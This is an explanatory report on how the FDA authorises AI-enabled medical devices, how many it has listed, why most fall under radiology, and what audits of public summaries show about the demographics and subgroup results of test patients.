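# Demographic reporting in the testing of FDA-authorised AI medical devices

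## How does an AI medical device reach the US market, and what is made public about it?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. By June 2026 it had counted about 1,450 authorised devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), going back to 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Most are for radiology. A typical one marks a possible fracture on an X-ray, or moves an urgent CT scan to the top of a radiologist's queue. These programs learn from examples, and one trained on few patients from a particular group may do worse for that group. Hospitals and patients therefore have reason to ask about the age, sex, race and ethnicity of the test patients, and whether the device worked equally well for each group.

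Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the FDA's published summaries for 691 AI-enabled devices authorised by July 2023. They found the demographic characteristics of the study population in 31 of the summaries. How to interpret this figure depends on how the FDA reviews devices and how much of the evidence is made public.

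### When software counts as a device

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the definition of a "device" in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which depends on the software's purpose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of health software from that definition, including, according to the Congressional Research Service, programs for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle and keeping patient records. Some software that gives doctors recommendations about a patient is also excluded if the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. A program that looks for a collapsed lung on an X-ray is still a device because it helps to diagnose disease, whether it runs on an ordinary hospital computer or inside the X-ray machine.

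Each device belongs to one of three risk classes, which Congress created in 1976. Class I is for low-risk products such as examination gloves. Their makers must meet only the "general controls" that apply to every device, such as registration with the FDA, good manufacturing practice and the reporting of adverse events. Class II is for moderate-risk devices and adds "special controls", which the FDA sets for each type of device and which can include performance tests. Class III covers devices, such as pacemakers, that support or sustain life, are substantially important in preventing harm to health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The FDA has put most AI-enabled devices in class II.

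### The three routes

The FDA's *PMA Approvals* explains that a new device with no equivalent on the market automatically falls into class III. Its maker then needs the agency's strictest form of permission, unless the device qualifies for one of the two easier routes.

**510(k) clearance** is named after a section of the Act. At least 90 days before it starts selling a device, the maker notifies the FDA and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an older device already legally on the market. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the order in which reviewers assess this claim. They check that the predicate is valid and that the two devices have the same intended use, then compare the technology. If it differs, they ask whether the difference raises new questions of safety and effectiveness. If the difference raises none, they check whether the maker's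 test methods are acceptable and whether the data show equivalence.

A product can fail to qualify for this route at several points. The FDA gives the example of a laser tool for dissecting embryos whose maker names a mechanical tool as the predicate. The laser's heat raises a question that did not arise for the mechanical tool, so the two are not equivalent. Changing the patient population, for instance from adults to children, can also disqualify a product because it can amount to a new intended use.

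A 510(k) applicant often needs no new clinical study, because it has to show only that its device is as safe and as effective as a predicate already on sale. The FDA also commits itself to asking for the least burdensome evidence that will settle the question. Its reviewers start with a description of the device, then consider laboratory and bench tests, and ask for clinical data if those fall short. The FDA tells applicants in *Content of a 510(k)* that most 510(k) devices do not need clinical data. In 2014 it said it requested such data for under 10 per cent of submissions, although that figure came from its Office of Device Evaluation, and a different office handled radiology. Makers of AI for medical images need images from real patients, but they can take them from hospital archives and run the finished program on them without enrolling anyone.

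Critics object to the chain of predicates that this creates. A predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k), and Lin and colleagues point out that this may have happened without rigorous clinical testing, so small risks could build up over generations of devices. They also cite a finding that a third of the AI-enabled devices cleared this way descend from devices with no AI. The FDA has acknowledged part of the problem. In its 2023 draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, it proposed that applicants prefer predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, but it left the legal test of equivalence unchanged.

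**De Novo** is the route for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The maker can apply after the FDA has rejected a 510(k), or directly if it concludes that nothing comparable is on the market. Reviewers weigh the device's probable benefits against its probable risks, and consider whether general controls, alone or with special controls, can reasonably assure its safety and effectiveness. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type in class I or II, and the product can then serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. In June 2021, for example, the FDA granted a De Novo request for an autism diagnosis aid from the company Cognoa. A year later it cleared another company's product, EarliPoint, by 510(k) under the same product code, the agency's label for a type of device.

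**Premarket approval** (PMA) is for class III devices. The applicant must prove that its own device is safe and effective for its intended use, without relying on another company's product. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the application normally has a section on laboratory studies and another on clinical investigations, which includes the study protocols, complications and tabulated data on every participant.

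AI-enabled devices rarely take this last route. Of the 691 that Lin and colleagues examined, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval (PMA). The FDA "clears" a device under 510(k) and "approves" one under a PMA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a 510(k) finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval", and a company that creates the impression of approval is misbranding its product.

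### What the FDA reads and what it publishes

FDA reviewers work from the full submission, which contains the proposed labels and instructions, the comparison with the predicate, the test data and the maker's answers to any further questions from the agency. The FDA tells applicants in general that an average 510(k) is about 35 pages long, but submissions for AI-enabled devices can be much longer. In the 2023 edition of its public list, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency described the full submission as often thousands of pages long, if not tens of thousands.

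People outside the FDA usually see only the public summary of a submission. For a 510(k), the applicant writes the summary and must leave out raw data, trade secrets and anything that identifies a patient. The FDA posts it about 30 days after the decision. The agency cautioned in 2023 that the summaries leave out most of what a full submission may contain, and that applicants' summaries "reflect what they consider important". It repeated the first point in its July 2025 update, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Federal rules set out only in broad terms what a summary must cover. A detail missing from the summary may still be in the file that the reviewers read.

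Some 510(k) applicants publish even less at the outset because they file a "510(k) statement" instead of a summary. The statement is a promise to send a copy of the submission, without trade secrets and patient identifiers, to anyone who asks in writing. For De Novo devices, FDA staff write a decision summary, which the agency has published voluntarily since 2010. The FDA also releases a summary of safety and effectiveness data for each premarket approval. These two routes are the best documented, but AI-enabled devices seldom use them.

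### Training sets, test sets and accuracy

To build such a device, a company collects a training set, often many thousands of images that doctors have labelled as showing or not showing a disease. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The company then measures the finished program's performance on a test set of different images, because a program can do well on the images it was trained on but fail on new ones.

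Suppose a test set contains X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung. The device flags 95 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 95 per cent. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without a collapsed lung and leaves the other 810 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, is 90 per cent.

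Suppose the maker also reports that 400 of the 1,000 patients were women. This is demographic reporting, which describes who was in the test. If the maker adds that the device caught 36 of the 40 women with a collapsed lung (90 per cent) and 59 of the 60 men with one (98 per cent), those are subgroup results. Only subgroup results show whether the device worked as well for women as for men.

### One summary, read through

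On 23 April 2025 the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise, chest X-ray software from the Sydney company Annalise-AI. The FDA (2025) released its clearance letter and the company's eight-page summary.

The Annalise-AI document begins with the software's intended use. The software checks X-rays for five findings: air that has escaped around the lung (pneumothorax), a dangerous form of this in which pressure builds up (tension pneumothorax), fluid around the lung, free air in the abdomen, and a collapsed vertebra. When it suspects one of these, it moves the X-ray up the queue. It never moves an X-ray down, and clinicians are not supposed to use it to rule out a finding. It is intended for patients aged 22 or older.

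The predicate is Annalise-AI's earlier triage product for chest X-rays. The company lists two differences, the set of findings and the AI models, and argues that neither raises new questions of safety.

The training set contained more than 750,000 X-ray studies. Annalise-AI gives no information about the patients, and the sentence that should name the makers of the X-ray machines breaks off after the word "including". The company reports more about the test set, which held 3,252 cases from four US hospital network sites and was separate from the training data. It had already used these images for three earlier submissions. At least two US board-certified radiologists read each case, with a third to settle disagreements, and their conclusions were treated as the correct answers.

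The company reports performance at several thresholds because the software produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger an alert. For pneumothorax, the lowest threshold in the table gives a sensitivity of 97.1 per cent and a specificity of 88.2 per cent. At the highest, sensitivity drops to 90.7 per cent and specificity rises to 96.7 per cent. A hospital that chooses a lower threshold will therefore miss fewer cases but get more false alarms.

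Annalise-AI reports patient demographics as ranges across the four groups of cases it assessed separately. Women made up 44.7 to 59.0 per cent of patients, Hispanic patients made up 6.5 to 8.3 per cent, and the mean age was between 62 and 67. The company reports race only as White (80.3 to 84.9 per cent), "Other" (12.9 to 17.4 per cent) or "Unavailable". This is more demographic detail than most makers provide, but it does not show how many Black or Asian patients were in the test.

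Annalise-AI gives no subgroup results, such as sensitivity or specificity by sex, age or race. It does warn that the device may perform differently on patients X-rayed lying face down, and that scarring may reduce its specificity for fluid around the lung. Subgroup figures for the rarer findings would have been imprecise anyway. Every sensitivity in the table for tension pneumothorax is a whole number of 125ths, which suggests that the test set held 125 such cases. If their racial mix matched the overall one, "Other" would account for between 16 and 22 of them.

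The performance section ends by claiming that the device provides effective triage "for non-contrast brain CT studies", but the device does not read brain scans. The same sentence appears, correctly, in the summary for a brain CT product from the same company, which the FDA (2023) had cleared two years earlier, and seems to have been copied from there.

In that earlier summary, the predicate was a competitor's product, and Annalise-AI had gathered a new test set. The summary again described the patients by sex, age, ethnicity and race but gave no results for any of these groups. It did split the results by the thickness of the CT slices. At the same threshold, the software detected 91.4 per cent of acute bleeds between the skull and the brain on thin slices and 82.4 per cent on thicker ones, a nine-point gap that a single pooled figure would have hidden.

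Other makers publish subgroup results without the demographic make-up of the test set. Lin and colleagues counted 60 summaries that broke down performance by patient characteristics, most often sex (49) or age (37), and less often race or ethnicity (17). They found demographic characteristics in only 31 summaries, so by their count at least 29 gave a breakdown without them. For example, a maker might report similar sensitivity in men and women but not how many of each it tested. The true number may be lower, because Lin and colleagues sort all 31 by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities and so may not have counted summaries that gave only age and sex.

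## How many AI devices has the FDA authorised, and why are most of them in radiology?

The FDA's public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised had 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Their decision dates run from September 1995 to 29 June 2026. The page was still dated 4 September, when the FDA updated the list, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of its device centre. The Congressional Research Service published a lower figure, about 1,450, on 10 June, before that update and an earlier one on 16 June.

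Of the 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96.2 per cent) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 (76.2 per cent). Cardiovascular devices come next with 154, followed by neurology with 73, anaesthesiology with 30, gastroenterology and urology with 27, and haematology with 22. Twelve other specialties account for the remaining 78.

### How the FDA compiles the list

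The FDA finds devices for the list itself, mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries or by checking how it has classified them, according to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. A device may therefore be absent if its summary never mentions AI. The FDA says the list is "not a comprehensive resource", but gives no estimate of how many devices it misses. It encourages makers to mention AI, and language models in particular, in their summaries so that it can find such devices more easily.

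The agency used to search more widely for devices to list. For the list's first version, which it released in September 2021 with 343 devices, it also went through makers' own data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA releases database of 343 authorized AI-powered medical devices*. It still used makers' published materials in 2024, when the list reached 950 devices, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Some differences between versions may come from changes in the search.

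The count also lags behind authorisations, because the FDA adds a device only after publishing its decision summary and updates the list at irregular intervals. Lenz (2025) pointed out in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the FDA made no update between September 2024 and July 2025. It then added 211 devices at once, by Carey's count.

Older versions of the list therefore undercount. The October 2023 version, which Lin and colleagues audited, had 691 devices. The September 2026 version has 807 with decision dates up to the same day in October 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide. Part of the gap is due to the time the FDA needed to process new decisions, since the 691 devices had decision dates no later than July 2023. The number of devices audited equals 43 per cent of the number on the current list.

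Each entry is one authorisation, so a product authorised several times appears several times. Aidoc, which sells triage software for scans, has 35 entries under six product names, mostly because it obtained a new clearance for each additional finding. Alshahrani merged entries with the same maker and a similar name, which reduced the 1,614 entries to about 1,195 products.

### Why totals for the end of 2025 differ

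The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to both *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) and *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026). RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*, a company summary of the FDA's update, gives 1,451 for the same date. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 at 5 December 2025, using the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology.

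The counts seem to differ mostly because they end on different dates. The list that the FDA posted in the first week of December 2025 ran only to the end of September, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*. RT Medical counted 72 more devices in the last quarter of the year. Adding them to Lunde's 1,357 gives 1,429, one short of the other studies' total, so Lunde's count probably stops at the end of September.

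The 1,451 figure is probably too high because it includes decisions from early 2026. The list had 1,524 entries at the end of March 2026, and RT Medical dated 92 of them to the first quarter of that year, which leaves 1,432 up to December 2025. Lee and Youn downloaded the list on 1 March and removed any decision dated after 31 December, which would explain their smaller number. Golshani and Joseph say they retrieved the list on 31 December 2025, but the version online that day ended in September, so they probably used a later one.

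The count also depends on how AI is defined. The consultancy Innolitics counted 295 AI clearances for 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review*, against 335 authorisations on the FDA's list. Innolitics keeps its own database and says it defines AI by industry norms, not by the FDA's definition.

### Growth since 1995

The oldest entry is PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears, which received premarket approval in 1995. Only 41 more devices followed in the next twenty years. The table gives IntuitionLabs' yearly counts from the September 2026 version of the list. They add up to Alshahrani's totals for each period.

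| Decision date | New entries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 42 |
| 2016 | 18 | 60 |
| 2017 | 27 | 87 |
| 2018 | 65 | 152 |
| 2019 | 80 | 232 |
| 2020 | 114 | 346 |
| 2021 | 129 | 475 |
| 2022 | 162 | 637 |
| 2023 | 226 | 863 |
| 2024 | 235 | 1,098 |
| 2025 | 335 | 1,433 |
| 2026, to 29 June | 181 | 1,614 |

Other counts of the same version differ by one or two devices in some years. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a total of 1,614, but the yearly figures it takes from that version add up to 1,616.

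Alshahrani estimated average growth of 35.3 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27.0 to 44.3 per cent. The yearly count rose by only 4 per cent in 2024 and then by 43 per cent in 2025. Alshahrani concludes that growth has not slowed, but the list gained 181 entries in the first half of 2026, only 3 per cent more than the 176 in the first half of 2025. The 2026 count will rise as the FDA adds devices whose summaries it had not yet published. Three in five entries date from 2023 or later, so an audit that stopped in 2022 or 2023 provides little information about most of the devices now on the list.

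### What "radiology" means on the list

The FDA assigns every device to a review panel named after a medical specialty. In all of these counts, "radiology" means that the radiology panel led the review, not that a radiologist uses the device. Lee and Youn give the example of software that spots an urgent finding on a scan, which belongs to the radiology panel even though emergency doctors or neurologists may act on the alert. Similarly, many home tests for sleep apnoea fall under anaesthesiology.

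Many of the radiology devices on the list do not make diagnoses. Alshahrani found that 399 entries, about a quarter of the list, have the product codes of imaging equipment, including 136 for ultrasound, 103 for CT and 100 for magnetic resonance (MR) systems. In these machines, AI typically builds the image from raw signals, removes noise, positions the patient or takes measurements. GE HealthCare, for instance, has clearances for software that positions patients in a CT scanner and software that reconstructs MR images, according to AuntMinnie's *GE HealthCare again tops FDA AI device list*.

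A further 466 entries fall under two codes for image-processing software. Together with the imaging equipment, they make up more than half the list. The codes are only a rough guide, because some entries under the ultrasound codes are software accessories and some image-processing programs produce measurements that doctors use in diagnosis. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* and found that measuring things in images was the most common use of AI.

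What a device does affects how to read the audits. A program that only removes noise from an MR image has no sensitivity to calculate, because it does not decide whether a patient is ill, but its maker can still report whose scans it used for testing.

### Radiology's share over time

Radiology came to dominate over time. Lee and Youn divided the 1,430 devices into four periods and used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated they were in a few specialties. Economists use this index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it is the sum of the squares of each specialty's share, so it would be 1 if every device belonged to one specialty and 0.1 if ten specialties had equal shares.

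| Period | Devices | Radiology | Radiology's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 15 | 35.7% | 0.181 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 118 | 62.1% | 0.427 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 347 | 85.5% | 0.738 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 614 | 77.5% | 0.612 |

The index adds little to radiology's percentage share. In 2023–2025, the square of that share accounted for 0.601 of the index's 0.612, and all the other specialties together accounted for 0.011. The index's fall from 0.738 to 0.612 is therefore almost entirely due to the fall in radiology's share.

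Researchers interpret that fall differently. Lee and Youn call it the first statistically significant reduction on record and treat it as a sign of diversification. Golshani and Joseph examined the same number of devices year by year and found no sustained downward trend, since radiology had at least 76 per cent of new authorisations in every year from 2020 to 2025. Alshahrani's longer series supports a cautious interpretation of the fall. Radiology's share was 76.8 per cent from January 2023 to June 2026, close to the 75.4 per cent for all the years before 2023, which makes 2020 to 2022 look like an unusual peak.

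Other specialties have nevertheless grown quickly from a low base. Alshahrani found that neurology rose from six entries in 2020–2022 to 53 between 2023 and June 2026, many of them for surgical navigation and robotic guidance. Gastroenterology and urology rose from four to 22, including 16 systems that look for polyps during a colonoscopy. Radiology still added far more devices, rising from 347 to 750. Pathology has only ten entries in total, and Golshani and Joseph found none under a psychiatric panel.

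### Why radiology leads

Of the usual explanations for radiology's lead, repeated clearances for large scanner makers are the best documented, because the FDA's list records who obtained each clearance. Seven companies (GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Canon, United Imaging, Fujifilm and Samsung) hold 288 of the 399 entries for imaging equipment. Their share of all entries, including software, rose from 9.5 per cent in 2016–2019 to 30.4 per cent in 2020–2022, when radiology's share peaked. Imaging equipment can account for up to two fifths of the increase in radiology entries between those periods.

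Estimates of how much a few makers dominate depend on how subsidiaries are counted. Golshani and Joseph counted every company name separately, and their largest maker had 51 entries. Alshahrani merged names that belong to the same group and found 109 entries for GE HealthCare.

These companies account for only part of radiology's lead. When Alshahrani merged repeat clearances of the same product, radiology's share fell only from 76.2 to 73.5 per cent. Without the 399 imaging-equipment entries, radiology still makes up at least 68 per cent of the remaining entries. Lee and Youn attributed 666 of the 1,094 radiology devices in their data to start-ups and 358 to large established firms. The split is approximate because they sorted many of the smaller companies by founding year and name.

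A maker of radiology software can usually find a predicate. Only 18 of the 1,230 radiology entries (1.5 per cent) went through De Novo or premarket approval, compared with 43 of 384 (11.2 per cent) in the other specialties. The difference remained when Alshahrani adjusted for the period of authorisation. One De Novo decision can also make many later clearances possible. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery on a CT scan, and 27 groups of companies have since obtained 85 clearances under the same product code.

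It is less clear whether predicates caused radiology's lead. Its devices may use the easier route more often because they carry less risk, and the list does not record a device's risk class. Alshahrani calls the predicate explanation plausible but could not measure how many suitable predicates each specialty had.

The first radiology device on the list, from 1998, is a computer-aided detection program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiology had barely a third of all entries before 2016, so this early start cannot explain much on its own. Later rule changes fit the timing better. In July 2017, the FDA created a class II type for software that helps diagnose breast lesions, so that later makers could use 510(k) instead of premarket approval (AuntMinnie, *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*). In January 2020, it also moved software that detects breast cancer, lung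 nodules and tooth decay on X-rays into class II (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*).

Radiology's share peaked in the three years that followed, but none of the three studies of the list tested whether the rules were the reason. The new types also hold relatively few devices. The codes for stroke and other triage software, breast diagnosis and wrist fractures, which all date from 2017 or 2018, together contain 118 entries, just under a tenth of radiology's total.

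Lee and Youn suggest that radiology had better data for training AI, as do Golshani and Joseph. Hospitals store scans in a common format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which came into use in the 1980s and 1990s, so developers could gather large sets of labelled images from many hospitals and machines. Most specialties had nothing comparable. This is a reasonable conjecture, but neither team measured the data available to each specialty, and both say that their work does not establish causes.

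There is some indirect support for the idea that the availability of data helps explain why most of the devices are in radiology. Lee and Youn point out that authorisations for polyp detection grew after researchers had assembled labelled videos of colonoscopies. They also cite an earlier comparison that found a similar concentration in radiology in Europe up to 2020. Europe has no 510(k) route, which suggests that the FDA's system of predicates is not the whole explanation.

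## What do audits of the FDA's public summaries show about the patients in the tests?

Since 2021 several teams have checked what the FDA's public summaries report about the test patients. They agree that few summaries give race or ethnicity. The share was roughly 4 per cent for devices authorised up to mid-2023 and 15 per cent for a group authorised in 2024. Their other figures differ widely. The share of summaries with some kind of "demographic" information ranges from 4 to 46 per cent, partly because makers have begun to report more and partly because the teams define the word differently. The audits cover only the public summaries, which may not include everything a maker tested.

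### The first counts

In February 2021 STAT, a US health news outlet, published one of the earliest counts, an investigation of more than 160 medical AI products. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Approved Many Medical Devices Without Making Clinical Data Public*, STAT found that the FDA had authorised the products without requiring makers to publicly document testing on patients of different genders, races and places. An FDA official replied that a new "action plan" would push makers to evaluate their products more rigorously.

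Feehan, Owen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*, report STAT's figures on 161 products authorised between 2012 and 2020. Public documents for 73 of them disclosed how much patient data the maker had used for validation. Of those 73, seven gave the racial make-up of the patients and 13 gave a breakdown by gender.

The seven products with a racial breakdown are 10 per cent of the 73 whose makers said how much patient data they had used, but only 4 per cent of all 161. For gender, the rates are 18 and 8 per cent. The lower rates are the ones comparable with most later audits, which divide by all the devices they examined. The 4 per cent figure is correct only if every maker that gave a racial breakdown also said how much patient data it had used.

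According to Allegretto, in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, a team led by Mihir Khunte of Brown University then examined the summaries of 151 medical imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021. About 64 per cent of the summaries mentioned using data from real patients in the validation. Only six summaries (4 per cent) described the patients' demographics, and 5.3 per cent gave the scanners' specifications. Khunte's team argued that buyers need both to judge whether a product suits their practice.

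The 54 summaries without clinical data may have had no patients to describe, but excluding them would raise the rate only to about 6 per cent, so they do not explain why it is low.

### Two audits of the same devices

Two teams independently audited the FDA's October 2023 list of just under 700 devices. In 2024, one team published a scoping review, a survey of what a body of documents contains. Later researchers often start from the review's results. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, measure progress against it, and Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, cite it as evidence of gaps in reporting.

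The review covered 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. It found some demographic description of the test patients in 153 summaries (22.1 per cent). Only 25 summaries (3.6 per cent) gave race or ethnicity, 81.6 per cent gave no age, and 99.1 per cent gave no socioeconomic information, such as income or education.

Lin and colleagues audited 691 devices. Three of them wrote rules for what to record, then six members of the team extracted the data and settled disagreements by discussion. Lin and colleagues found "demographic characteristics" in 31 summaries (4.5 per cent) and subgroup results, which they call bias assessments, in 60 (8.7 per cent). Five of the 60 gave results by body mass index, one by diabetes and one by skin tone.

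One team found demographic information in 153 summaries, while Lin and colleagues found it in 31, probably because they counted only summaries that gave the patients' racial or ethnic make-up. Their results table sorts all 31 by the share of minority patients. The main text of their article does not define "demographic characteristics", but it would be odd if 49 summaries had split their results by sex while only 31 described the patients at all.

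Lin and colleagues report that 95.5 per cent of devices lacked demographic information, but the number fits race and ethnicity only. It does not show that 95.5 per cent of summaries also left out age and sex. On this reading the two audits agree well, with 25 summaries reporting race or ethnicity in one and 31 in the other.

In the same article, Lin and colleagues write that 80.7 per cent of recent devices still lacked relevant demographic information about the patients used for training or testing. They also report that 19.3 per cent of recent devices had a bias assessment. The 80.7 per cent is almost certainly the share of recent summaries without subgroup results, because the two percentages add up to exactly 100. It is not a separate count of summaries that failed to describe their patients, so it cannot be compared with the 95.5 per cent to show progress.

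### Devices authorised in 2024

Almarie and colleagues examined 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, extracting the data by hand from the 510(k) and De Novo summaries. They found the sex of the test patients in 73 summaries (43.5 per cent) and race or ethnicity in 26 (15.5 per cent). At least one of the two appeared in 77 summaries (45.8 per cent). They list age among the variables they extracted, but their results cover only sex and race or ethnicity.

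The abstract reports that 15.5 per cent of devices "provided demographic data", but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that 142 of the 168 summaries gave no demographic data, when only 91 gave neither sex nor race.

Almarie and colleagues' cohort probably covers only the first nine months of 2024, because they read the FDA's list on 17 May 2025, during the long gap between updates that Lenz noted. According to Carey, the next update added devices cleared since 28 September 2024. The FDA's current list has 235 decisions from 2024.

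In the device-by-device table published by Almarie and colleagues, six of the nine De Novo devices have figures for race or ethnicity, compared with 20 of the 159 devices (13 per cent) cleared through 510(k). One reason may be that FDA staff write the De Novo summaries. Another may be that makers of De Novo devices, which have no predicate, have to collect more evidence from patients. The table is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

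The summaries give figures for race or ethnicity for 13 of the 125 radiology devices (10 per cent), compared with 13 of the 43 other devices (30 per cent). The difference is smaller for sex, at 51 of 125 (41 per cent) compared with 22 of 43 (51 per cent). Makers of radiology devices that only improve or measure images may see less reason to describe the patients. Archives of scans may also lack information on race, which would make it harder for companies that test their software on old images to report it.

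Demographic reporting can vary within one product family. The table has two 2024 entries for clearances of the EPIQ and Affiniti ultrasound systems. One lists 56.3 per cent of the patients as women and 53.8 per cent as Black, while the other gives neither sex nor race.

Some entries in the table look like mistakes. A cervical cancer screening system is listed with 52 per cent women, which is very unlikely to be right for the patients in its test. The O-arm O2, a scanner for spinal surgery, has the same percentages of White and Black patients as a prostate imaging program, and its racial groups add up to 108 per cent. Almarie and colleagues had no summary file for three devices but still counted them among the 168. Errors on this scale would change the totals only slightly. If the O-arm figures are wrong, for example, the number of summaries that reported race would fall from 26 to 25.

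### The racial mix of the test patients

Lin and colleagues found demographic characteristics in 31 summaries. In 13 of these, less than 20 per cent of the study's patients were from racial or ethnic minorities. The share was between 20 and 50 per cent in nine summaries and above 50 per cent in the other nine. The researchers conclude that minority patients were under-represented.

The three bands give only weak support for that conclusion. Whether a test population is representative depends on who will use the device, so a test for a disease that mostly affects one group should include more patients from that group. The middle band is also wide enough to contain both well-balanced and unbalanced studies. The 13 studies with few minority patients are a clearer concern, because a small group gives an imprecise estimate of how well a device works for its members. But those 13 are a small and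 perhaps unusual sample, since 660 summaries gave no such figure. Companies with a diverse test set have more reason to publish its make-up, so the unreported studies may be less diverse than the reported ones.

The 2024 devices show a similar spread. Excluding the doubtful O-arm entry, more than 80 per cent of patients were White in at least eight of the 26 summaries with racial data. These include the summaries for DermaSensor, which assesses skin cancer risk (97.1 per cent), and a home eye scanner from Notal Vision (about 96 per cent).

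Some of the 26 give very little information. For TRAQinform IQ, software that assesses how a cancer responds to treatment, race was unknown for 72.8 per cent of patients. For HeartKey Rhythm, which detects abnormal heart rhythms, it was unknown for 60 per cent. The 2025 summary for Annalise-AI's chest X-ray software divides patients into White, "Other" and "Unavailable". An audit that only records whether a summary mentions race would count all three the same as a complete breakdown.

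### Sex-specific data and "fairness" evidence

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices on the FDA's list at 31 August 2024. For 505 of them, the public documents reported a clinical performance study, which is a test of the device on patient data. For 218, the documents stated that the maker had done no such study, and for the other 180 they did not say whether the maker had done one.

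Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 145 devices and on age subgroups for 117. They report these as 28.7 and 23.2 per cent of the 505 devices with a clinical study. As shares of all 903 devices, the figures are 16.1 and 13.0 per cent. Counting only devices with a clinical study is fairer to makers, because a device not tested on patients has no patients to describe. It may overstate the reporting rate, though, since some of the 180 unclear cases probably involved patients too. If all of them did, the rate for sex would be 21.2 per cent.

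It is also unclear what Windecker and colleagues counted as "sex subgroups". Lin and colleagues found separate results for men and women for only 49 of their 691 devices. Windecker and colleagues examined about 212 more devices, so if both teams applied the same rule, about 96 of the extra devices (45 per cent) would need to have results by sex. That is more than twice the rate at which Lin and colleagues found any subgroup results among recent devices. Windecker and colleagues probably also counted summaries that only stated how many patients were men and women. Their figures should therefore not be taken as evidence that makers checked whether devices worked equally well for both.

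Salih and colleagues took their criteria from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline that sets out six principles for trustworthy AI in healthcare: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. A summary met the fairness criterion if it reported subgroup analyses, steps to reduce bias, or an evaluation of performance differences between populations. It could therefore meet the criterion without stating how many patients belonged to each group.

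One audit began with 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025. A program searched the text for keywords, and seven researchers then judged whether each mention was real evidence or a passing reference. The researchers dropped 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence and analysed the other 519, of which 130 (25.0 per cent) had evidence on fairness.

The choice of denominator matters even more here, because the 130 are 25.0 per cent of the 519 summaries that Salih and colleagues kept but only 11.8 per cent of all 1,105. The selection is also hard to follow. The team dropped 586 summaries because they had no evidence on any of the six principles, but 128 of those it kept had none either. Without those 128, the rate would have been 33.2 per cent.

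Salih and colleagues' keyword search may also have missed relevant summaries. The keywords include "bias" and "fairness" but not "sex", "age", "race" or "subgroup", the words a company would normally use to report results for separate groups. The team checked some summaries without keywords by hand, but their count still looks low compared with that of Lin and colleagues, who found subgroup results for 19.3 per cent of the recent devices in their sample. At that rate, Salih and colleagues should have found about 190 cases in the summaries from 2022 onwards alone.

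### Why the figures differ

The table puts the main audits on a common footing by dividing each count by all the devices that the team examined.

| Audit | Devices | What the team counted | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAT, in Feehan and colleagues | 161, authorised 2012–2020 | Racial make-up | 4.3% |
| STAT, in Feehan and colleagues | 161, authorised 2012–2020 | Gender breakdown | 8.1% |
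| Khunte's team, in Allegretto | 151 imaging algorithms, 2008–2021 | Patient demographics | 4.0% |
| 2024 scoping review, in Salih and colleagues | 692, to 2023 | Race or ethnicity | 3.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | Demographic characteristics, probably race or ethnicity | 4.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | Results for any patient group | 8.7% |
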